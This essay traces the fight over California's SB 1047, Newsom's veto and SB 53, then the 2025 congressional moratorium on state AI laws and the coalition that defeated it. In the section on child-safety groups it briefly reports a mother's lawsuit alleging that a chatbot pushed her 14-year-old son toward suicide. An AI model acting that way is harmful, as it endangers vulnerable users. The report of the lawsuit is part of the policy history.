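OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the amendments. It supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that this was the federal government's job. It reasoned that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that the agencies that understand them are federal. States that hired their own experts would compete for the few qualified people. OpenAI also thought that decisions about open and closed models were tied to export controls and investment rules, which states do not set.

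Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill. This is nearly right. OpenAI did mention the safety protocols and the state's enforcement powers, but it objected to California being the one to oversee them.

Andreessen Horowitz also thought the bill might be unconstitutional. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, and the firm believed SB 1047 had huge burdens and almost no benefits. It cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's pork rules, in which most of the justices accepted that courts may weigh burdens against benefits. But California won that case, so the precedent did not clearly support the firm's argument.

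The sponsors mainly replied that Congress was not going to act. Wiener said that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Gandhi added that any AI law Congress did pass could override California's.

Later events favoured the sponsors on this point. OpenAI had cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of federal progress. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had warned that a future administration could rescind the order, and Trump did so in January 2025. But OpenAI's argument about expertise still applies to any state that tries to regulate weapons risks, whatever Congress does.

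### Start-ups

Wiener usually told start-ups that the bill did not cover them, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz, which had stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, disagreed. Several of its start-ups had raised more than $100 million, mostly to pay for training. The version of the bill it read also covered some retrained models with no minimum cost. The firm expected computing thresholds to become outdated quickly, as they had in the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone.

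The amendments addressed part of this objection by setting a $10 million minimum cost for retrained models. The supercomputer comparison is a stronger argument against a limit based only on computing power. SB 1047 also had a $100 million threshold for training cost, which would exclude models that were cheap to train even if they used a lot of computing power.

Objections about the bill's indirect effects were harder to dismiss. Start-ups that build on other companies' models could lose access if a large developer stopped publishing weights, even if the law never applied to the start-ups themselves. Lofgren and her California colleague Anna Eshoo also worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect themselves. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply safely with the same requirements (Lofgren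 and Eshoo, 2024). Concern about concentrated corporate power was therefore a reason to oppose the bill, although it had also led Economic Security California Action to join the coalition supporting it.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Wiener pointed out that moving would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. He had heard the same prediction before California passed its 2018 privacy law, and the industry stayed. Researchers at leading AI companies told Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing for The American Prospect, that the prediction was nonsense.

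Lovely also obtained the full wording of a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce was promoting, in which 46% of respondents opposed the bill and 28% supported it after the pollster told them that small start-ups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% support when it asked about companies that cause catastrophes after failing to take precautions. That wording was fairer but also hard to disagree with. Neither poll is good evidence of Californians' views on the bill, which most of them had probably never heard of.

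### The Democrats in Congress

On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Their objections largely repeated those in Lofgren's earlier letter. They wrote that safety methods were "still in their infancy", that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios", and that developers could not reasonably control what every user did. They saw "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

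In her own statement the next day, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and stressed that AI "springs from" California. She repeated the criticism on the radio station KQED, saying the state had a responsibility not to pass a bill "that does not do the job". Lovely reported that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

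The eight sent their letter on the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill, so they were criticising the old text. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. They praised the amendments and supported CalCompute, the protection for whistleblowers and the new public reports. But they still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for the bill's core requirements. They also doubted that California could keep dangerous open models out, since a developer in another state could publish one online.

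In the same letter, they argued that California should defer to the federal government. Both had fought to protect the state's privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution from federal preemption, but they thought the national interest in AI was large enough to justify an exception for SB 1047. Within a year, Republicans made a similar case for stopping every state from enforcing its AI laws.

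A simple left–right explanation does not fit these Democrats, since Khanna is a well-known progressive and Correa belongs to the moderate Blue Dog Coalition. In a statement to SiliconANGLE (2024), Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed and said he had been pushing for AI rules to protect workers and limit "an increase in wealth disparity". He objected to this bill because he thought it would be ineffective and would punish small businesses and individual entrepreneurs.

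### Newsom's veto

Newsom had hinted at his doubts in May 2024, when he told an AI symposium that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it overregulated or chased "a shiny object". He added that the state had an obligation to lead. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted his warning in September when it asked him to veto the bill.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted some of the opponents' arguments and rejected others. He agreed that the law should consider how people use AI. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also agreed that there was too little evidence, and said he would not settle for a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

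But Newsom rejected OpenAI's view that frontier safety was a federal matter. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he disagreed with the view that the state had no role in addressing national security risks. He worried about curtailing innovation but did not mention liability, open-weight models or start-ups.

The veto message repeats a phrase from Lofgren's August letter, in which she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". This suggests that Newsom or his staff had read the letter, but it does not prove that it changed his mind. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she welcomed the veto and repeated her view that the issue belonged at the federal level, which Newsom had just declined to accept.

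Newsom's two main criticisms of the bill are also hard to satisfy together. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a better law might have to cover more developers, including the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, nonetheless thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism" and "doomerism". Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" and said it left companies with voluntary promises that nobody could enforce.

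### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to study how California should regulate frontier models. Their report recommended basing policy on evidence and balancing transparency against security risks. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented as a response to the report. SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 and relies mainly on disclosure. According to PYMNTS's *California Eyes Regulating AI Models*, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report on the risks of new models. Newsom had clearly softened, and Li, who had opposed Wiener's first bill, helped lay the groundwork for his second. OpenAI's position changed less. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) still warned about a patchwork of state laws, but it now asked California to lead in aligning state rules with national standards.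 A year earlier, it had wanted frontier regulation left to Washington. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* still argued that state AI rules hold back progress and favour companies with powerful lobbyists.

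## The Republican case for stopping state AI laws

Before California's Legislature passed SB 1047, Adam Thierer, a scholar at the free-market R Street Institute, already wanted Congress to stop state AI laws. He proposed a moratorium on them in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium in their budget bill.

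### The House text

The moratorium was one subsection of a 1,038-page bill. It followed a provision giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws already in force, though states could still have passed new ones. The full text appears in *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) by the Transparency Coalition, which opposed the moratorium.

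The ban defined an automated decision system broadly, as any computational process, whether AI or ordinary statistics, that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. Credit scoring could meet this definition. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. House of Representatives passes proposal to prohibit enforcement* (2025), thought the ban could also affect laws on online safety and age verification.

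The moratorium would still have let states enforce laws that mainly made AI easier to deploy, for example by simplifying permits. States could also have applied general laws to AI if those laws treated comparable systems without AI the same way, and charged reasonable fees on the same terms. Republicans added an exemption for criminal penalties shortly before the House vote. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that it would protect the enforcement of laws against child sexual abuse material.

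The drafting left some doubt about whether general laws would survive the moratorium. The text used "and" to join its conditions about a law's purpose, equal treatment and fees, so a court might have required a law to meet all of them. Few consumer protection laws are mainly meant to help companies deploy AI. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, treated the conditions as separate exceptions. On their reading, a general privacy law would survive, but a new clause requiring impact assessments only from companies using AI might not.

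They advised states worried about AI discrimination in lending to write rules for all automated lending decisions, not just those made by AI. The moratorium might have blocked these rules too, because it covered automated decision systems as well as AI. A law against all lending discrimination, whether by people or software, would have been less likely to be blocked.

Democrats tried to strike the moratorium in committee and lost on a party-line vote. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said Congress would work on a bipartisan AI law and try to lift the ban before the ten years were up. Obernolte later called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters never expected to leave committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He may have been playing down a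 defeat, since he had argued at a May 2025 hearing that the country needed the moratorium.

### The broadband condition

On 5 June, Ted Cruz released a Senate version that was tied, to satisfy the Byrd rule, to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal programme that subsidises internet connections. It gave BEAD another $500 million, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure as well as broadband, and denied the money to any state that enforced AI laws. Cruz's summary, quoted in the news article *Ted Cruz bill*, said this would stop states that took the money from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) pointed out that the new text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties.

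The Senate parliamentarian accepted the provision on 21 June, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that the approved text called the ban a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium, although it still lasted ten years.

Cruz released another revision on 25 June. He now said a state would have to pause its AI laws only if it took some of the new $500 million. His office said the Congressional Budget Office agreed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, replied that the text still held the whole $42 billion "hostage".

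The disagreement was possible because the federal government had committed BEAD's original money to the states, but the states had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell used the example of Utah, which was due $317 million and had a law requiring businesses to tell customers when they were talking to an AI. Cantwell argued that Utah would have to promise not to enforce such laws before it could pay any broadband company, even if it wanted none of the new money.

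In *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) supported part of each side's case. As Cruz said, one clause applied the pause only to money committed after the bill became law. But another let the Commerce Department take back any BEAD grant from a state that broke the pause, even one made before the bill. A state that accepted a small share of the new money and then accidentally broke the pause could therefore lose all its broadband funding. A state that refused the new money would be safer, but if the department took back its grant for another reason, such as wasteful spending, the state would have to accept the pause to get the money again.

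By 30 June, Cruz had agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, and his office accepted that states taking the extra money could lose their older grants. Cantwell argued that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, could force states to take the money by rejecting any broadband plan that did not include it. Cruz's office denied this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

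If Cruz was right about the text, his plan would probably not have produced a single national market. Divided equally among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, and California could easily have refused that sum and kept its laws. Lutnick seemed to expect more, posting that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". Cantwell took his post as evidence that the administration meant to use all the money.

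### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and supporters of the moratorium argued that AI is plainly such trade. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made this case in a December 2025 post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media group. He wrote that companies may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. Obernolte made the same argument in remarks quoted in a Lawfare commentary, and added that fifty sets of state rules would be "an enormous barrier to entry for innovation".

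The Supreme Court's pork decision, which Andreessen Horowitz had cited against SB 1047, is a problem for part of this argument because it let California set standards for goods from elsewhere. The R Street Institute replied that farmers can raise some pigs for California and the rest for other states, but that AI depends on shared national infrastructure and often needs one rule. The reply is convincing for rules about training, because a company trains a frontier model once for the whole country. It is less convincing for a rule that chatbots must identify themselves, which a company can follow in Utah and ignore in Nevada. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, also found the case for federal regulation strongest for model development, but the moratorium covered far more than that.

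Supporters also had to explain why Congress should remove state rules before writing any of its own. Frazier and Thierer answered that Congress had done so before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet but created no federal ones, and existing laws continued to protect the public. They also cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. The Institute for Law & AI objected that this ban was much narrower than the AI moratorium, and that an equivalent ban would have blocked state laws regulating aeroplanes in general.

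### Small companies, California and China

Cruz warned in May 2025 that without small AI companies, technology giants would "corner the market", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Large companies can hire lawyers to help them follow fifty sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to afford them. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the cost of complying a "complete barrier to entry" in a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument for small businesses that use AI.

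This argument is weaker against bills like SB 1047, whose $100 million threshold exempts most small developers. *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025), an opinion article in the National Law Review, argued that complicated state laws could still scare off investment in start-ups, even if the laws applied only to large models. Larger firms also wanted the moratorium. Its supporters included the Consumer Technology Association and, as Axios reported, the Meta-backed American Edge Project. Their support suggests that the larger firms did not see state rules as a useful barrier against competitors, though it does not refute Cruz.

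A different argument, about California, was that companies would have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Thierer (2025) made it to a House subcommittee in September 2025, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, that states stop being the policy laboratories that supporters of federalism describe when their rules affect everyone else: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment".

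Thierer's argument partly conflicts with the one about fifty rulebooks, because if every company followed California's rules nationwide, each would have only one rulebook. The two arguments are consistent if a few large states pass strict laws that differ from each other, and Thierer named New York as well as California. But the Carnegie Endowment found in September 2025 that no state was about to set national policy in this way. Colorado had passed a sweeping law, but other states had not followed, and Colorado's leaders were considering changing it.

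Finally, supporters argued that state laws would slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Cruz's committee said its provision would help the United States "beat China in the AI race", and Thierer compared a patchwork of state laws to shooting oneself in the foot. None of them estimated how much time American companies would lose. Thierer's main evidence was Europe, where he blamed heavy regulation for a weak digital economy. But Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, which makes Europe an example of strict regulation rather than fragmented regulation. A strict federal law could slow American companies just as much, so the China argument supports light regulation more than it supports national regulation.

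### How many laws states have passed

Supporters often measured the patchwork of state laws by counting bills. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that states and cities had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under half a year. Sacks later cited 1,200 bills and said that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions". But most bills never become law, and many that pass impose no duties on AI companies.

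Hayden (2026) counted the laws that states enacted in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Hayden did not oppose preemption in principle. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) reported a separate count from the University of Florida in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, written for AEI.

| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws regulating AI companies |
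|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayden, from MultiState.ai's figures | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 26 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 100, in 38 states | No figure |
| Hayden's own review | 2023–2025 | No figure | 276 | 33, in 12 states |

By these figures, only about one bill in eight became law in 2025, and about one in 44 became a law that regulated AI companies directly. Many of the other laws funded research, set up committees or governed how state agencies use AI. Another 82 laws from 2023 to 2025 dealt with deepfakes. The figure of 33 depends on what counts as regulating a company, since Hayden's review also lists 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states. Even so, companies had to comply with far fewer laws than the number of bills suggests.

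Frazier and Thierer argued that even two state laws could be expensive for AI developers, who would face two sets of reports and outside audits if New York and Illinois both passed the bills they were considering in 2025. Thierer added that states defined basic terms such as "high risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. Some Democratic governors also worried about a patchwork of state laws. Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI law, supported a pause of several years so that Congress could write a national one.

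Another reply was that Congress should act while there were still few state laws, because a real patchwork would be much harder to remove. Obernolte believed that state legislatures had blocked a federal privacy law because they were attached to their own versions, and he expected the same to happen with AI. The National Law Review article argued that the auditors New York planned to require would lobby to keep their work, and that large AI companies might defend rules that kept out competitors.

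These replies are reasonable, but they support a narrower measure than the moratorium. Rules in two or three large states are a reason to preempt state regulation of frontier models, but not to preempt state laws against deepfakes of election candidates. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Thierer suggested a narrower option in his testimony to Congress, which was to override state rules on frontier models and compulsory bias audits but leave states free to regulate AI in their own police forces, schools and elections.

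### Free markets and states' rights

Conservatives who usually defended both free markets and states' rights had to choose between them on the moratorium. Cruz told a Politico conference that he supported states' rights but that AI needed "one clear federal standard", according to MeriTalk.

Some supporters denied that there was a conflict. The National Law Review article compared state AI laws to the states' separate trade policies in the 1780s, which James Madison complained were undermining each other. The framers of the Constitution responded by giving Congress power over interstate commerce, so on this view preemption is part of federalism. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, added in *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* that federal control stops large states such as California from regulating everyone else. On that argument, a conservative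 in Texas could support preemption as a defence against California's rules.

Others stressed how much power the states would keep. States could still apply general laws on fraud or discrimination to AI, and Obernolte said Congress only needed to "go first" and define the states' "lanes". Cruz argued in the end that no state had to take part, because the pause was a condition on money that states could turn down.

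Of these arguments, the one about California persuaded conservatives most, but the moratorium did not distinguish between states whose rules reached beyond their borders and states that governed only their own residents. It would have applied to Republican states too. It threatened Utah's disclosure law and a broad AI law that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, signed on 22 June. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Texas law would probably jeopardize the state's share of Cruz's $500 million, although Texas is Cruz's own state.

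In the last week of June, Republican senators Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, Steve Daines of Montana and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming were still undecided, weighing federalism against interstate commerce, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025).

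## The alliance that defeated the moratorium

By the last week of June 2025, most Republican governors, the Teamsters union, the NAACP and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser and *War Room* podcast host, all wanted the Senate to drop the moratorium. They would have struggled to agree on an AI law, but to defeat the moratorium they only had to agree that states should keep the power to pass their own.

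### State officials

On 16 May, before the House voted, 40 state attorneys general urged Congress to drop the ban (Insurance Journal, 2025). They included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, and a Democrat from California. They called it "irresponsible" to stop the states from acting while Congress itself was failing to act.

In June, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent a similar letter. Of these, 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. On 27 June, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors asked the leaders of both houses to remove the provision. They made up a majority of the party's governors, according to Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints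 from states*. Greg Abbott of Texas, who had signed his state's AI law five days earlier, was not among them.

The governors praised the rest of the budget bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But they objected that Congress would suspend laws such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, with no federal rules yet written to replace them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* also quotes their complaint that Congress was doing this "without a thoughtful public debate".

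Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed the moratorium on principle, saying he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do" on any issue, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). Most of the state officials had more practical reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years. She may also have had a political motive, because her husband was challenging John Cornyn, one of the two US senators she wrote to (The Dallas Express, 2025). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, told Pluribus News that ten years was "a lifetime in technology".

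### Children, performers and Big Tech

Online child-safety groups also organised before the House vote. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of media, and three other groups led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online wrote separately in late June. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

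In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn was the leading Republican ally of these groups and of performers. She had recently reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act, a bipartisan bill that would require technology companies to shield children from material such as posts about eating disorders. She also wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's law against AI imitations of performers' voices. But in the last week of June, Axios (2025) reported, she privately offered Cruz a two-year moratorium that would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits over injuries and laws on children's online safety.

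The populist right's opposition began with hostility to the technology companies. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, promised on Bannon's podcast on 24 June to get the provision out of the bill. Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs a conservative group called the Article III Project, called it an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". The Associated Press traced this anger partly to the COVID-19 pandemic and recent elections, when many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their speech. The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium because it worried about Big Tech's "worst abuses" and AI's effect on children and working families.

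Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in the House and then admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it. She opposed the moratorium because of states' rights and because "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. She told reporters she would vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the provision, according to The Daily Signal. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so Republican leaders could not ignore her.

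Some on the right also had religious objections to AI. Joe Allen, a regular on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous" things a person could do. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the main concern on the right was humanity's special place in creation. Unlike a dislike of Google or Meta, this concern would apply just as much to an AI built by a small company or a government.

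### Unions, civil rights groups and Democrats

Unions opposed the moratorium because they expected AI to replace workers and wanted states to be able to respond. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents more than 40,000 people, warned that AI was disrupting jobs in ports, warehouses and hospitals. Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters president, made his case to conservatives on the Fox News website. He argued that nobody could claim to believe in states' rights and then give Silicon Valley control over how Americans work.

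Civil rights and consumer groups focused on decisions that software already makes about people. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights gave the example of a system that denies someone life-saving health care and leaves them with no legal remedy. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) reports that more than 140 organisations signed a letter to House leaders on 19 May. By 25 June, groups were rejecting every possible version of the moratorium in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), leaving no room for the kind of compromise Blackburn was seeking.

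Some groups on the left were less firm. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought preemption might have had a role if Congress had first written a good federal standard, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Blackburn took almost the same position, although she had different federal laws in mind.

Democratic senators took little political risk by opposing the moratorium, because they already opposed the bill that contained it. In a Senate speech on 3 June, Merkley (2025, *AI Civil Rights Act*) attacked the bill's health care cuts and tax cuts before he attacked the moratorium. Republican opponents had to criticise part of their president's main bill of the year, so their opposition is better evidence of how strongly they felt about AI or about state powers.

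### Safety advocates

Several groups from the fight over SB 1047 also opposed the moratorium. Encode, which had sponsored that bill as Encode Justice, jointly led the letter of 21 May. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, lobbied members of Congress and publicised the state lawmakers' letter. The Alliance for Secure AI prepared advertisements for conservative viewers of Fox News streaming and Newsmax. According to The Texas Tribune, the advertisements reminded viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had once worried about AI "going rogue".

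Anthropic also lobbied against the moratorium, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times. The White House was reportedly annoyed, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had been more sympathetic to Cruz, telling him at a May hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

In public, safety advocates often talked about harms other than catastrophe. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told The Texas Tribune that states needed to be able to respond to new concerns about jobs or online safety. This was sensible because those concerns had far more supporters in the Senate. States also had many laws on deepfakes and children's safety to defend, but no state law like SB 1047 was in force yet.

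The opponents' main letters were:

| Date in 2025 | Who signed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | State attorneys general of both parties | 40 |
| 19 May | Groups of tech workers, teachers, artists and others | More than 140 |
| 21 May | Child-safety, youth and other advocacy groups | 77 |
| June | State lawmakers of both parties | 260 |
| 27 June | Republican governors | 17 |
| 30 June | Child-safety, consumer, AI safety and other groups | More than 130 |

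The three totals for organisations overlap, because some groups signed more than one letter.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

On Wednesday 25 June, Blackburn sent Senate Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing the moratorium, which Hawley also signed. By Thursday, Republican and Democratic senators were discussing an amendment to remove the provision, a Democratic aide told The Texas Tribune. The governors sent their letter on Friday.

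Cruz was still confident on Saturday. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a Republican who voted to remove his provision would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He doubted that many Republicans were "eager to defy President Trump" and dismissed Blackburn's idea of a two-year pause.

On Sunday 29 June, the two senators agreed on a five-year moratorium. Their text exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, but still covered laws aimed at AI models and automated decisions (Gross, 2025, *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*). Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the text. She also hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

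The text listed these laws as examples of "generally applicable" laws. States could keep enforcing such laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

At 9:55 that evening, Bullock and Arnold published an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI arguing that the condition would probably cancel the exceptions. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden, and a court could easily call that disproportionate. The condition followed a list that ended with common law, the rules judges develop through their decisions. A court might have applied the condition only to common law, but the comma before the condition suggested that it covered the whole list. Companies would probably also have been able to sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, so even a law that survived could have spent years in court.

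The analysis found that the deal made the moratorium stricter in one respect. The previous draft had exempted generally applicable laws without applying this test. Under the deal, some previously exempt laws on facial recognition or data protection might fail it.

The R Street Institute, which had first proposed a moratorium, thought the compromise text simply named some of the generally applicable laws that were already exempt. If so, Blackburn had gained reassurance but not much new protection. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, however, she had put the laws she cared about at greater risk.

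### From the deal to the vote

Senators returned at 9 a.m. on Monday 30 June to begin voting on amendments, according to Punchbowl News' *Up next for the Senate*. Two campaigns against the compromise were already under way.

More than 130 organisations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to the Senate that the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise would expose nearly any state law to a challenge. The AFL-CIO (2025), the country's largest federation of unions, called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original. It asked senators to support an amendment by Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey that would remove the whole provision. Common Sense Media complained that Blackburn and Cruz had written their text "without our input", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's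 *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

Davis and Bannon ran the other campaign. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, in The Verge, gives the fullest account of it. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show. Bannon had assumed the issue was settled because Blackburn had accepted the deal. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". They spent much of the day urging listeners to contact their senators, and Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts in total. That would be an average of 90 per senator, although most probably went to Republicans.

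Bannon also spoke to Blackburn that morning and promised to support her if she left the deal. At about 6 p.m. he announced on his show that she had left. A Republican aide told reporters that she had not, but at 8 p.m. she confirmed that she had. In her statement, which *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) printed in full, she thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most".

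An hour later, Blackburn filed her own amendment to strike the provision, with Cantwell and Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, as cosponsors. The Congressional Record (2025) lists three more cosponsors who signed on that day: Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, and the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim.

Cruz told a reporter at about 10 p.m. that "the night is young". His best remaining hope was Trump, who had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", by Cruz's account. Supporters of the moratorium expected a public statement from the president at 1 a.m., but none came. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies on AI safety, recalled that around then everyone on the Senate floor realised the votes were not there. Cruz withdrew the compromise and backed Blackburn's amendment, which passed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. He acknowledged that many of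 his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

### Why Blackburn withdrew

Bannon and Davis both claimed credit for the result. Davis said that Google and Meta had their amnesty "in the bag" on Monday morning until he and Bannon intervened. Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen much the same, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Van Beek's view carries some weight because his own side could also claim credit. But Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

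In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) mentioned the governors and attorneys general who had opposed the moratorium, but not Bannon, Davis or her own deal with Cruz. The omission is only weak evidence that Bannon and Davis did not influence her, because a senator has obvious reasons not to say that a podcaster changed her mind.

IAPP, which had no stake in the outcome, reported that the letter from the 130 organisations appeared to have prompted her reversal. It said she asked Cruz to remove the "undue or disproportionate burden" language and withdrew her support when he refused. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that advocacy groups had taken Bullock and Arnold's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. It also reported the calls from Bannon and Davis, and concluded that the combined efforts had worked.

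IAPP's account is the more convincing explanation of why Blackburn changed her mind. It fits her complaint about the "current language", and Bullock and Arnold had identified the problem about ten hours before Davis phoned Bannon. Bannon's early announcement shows that he had access to Blackburn, but not that he influenced her. Still, his promise of support probably made it easier for her to break with Cruz and the White House. IAPP also reported that her withdrawal had annoyed committee leaders and made them much less likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

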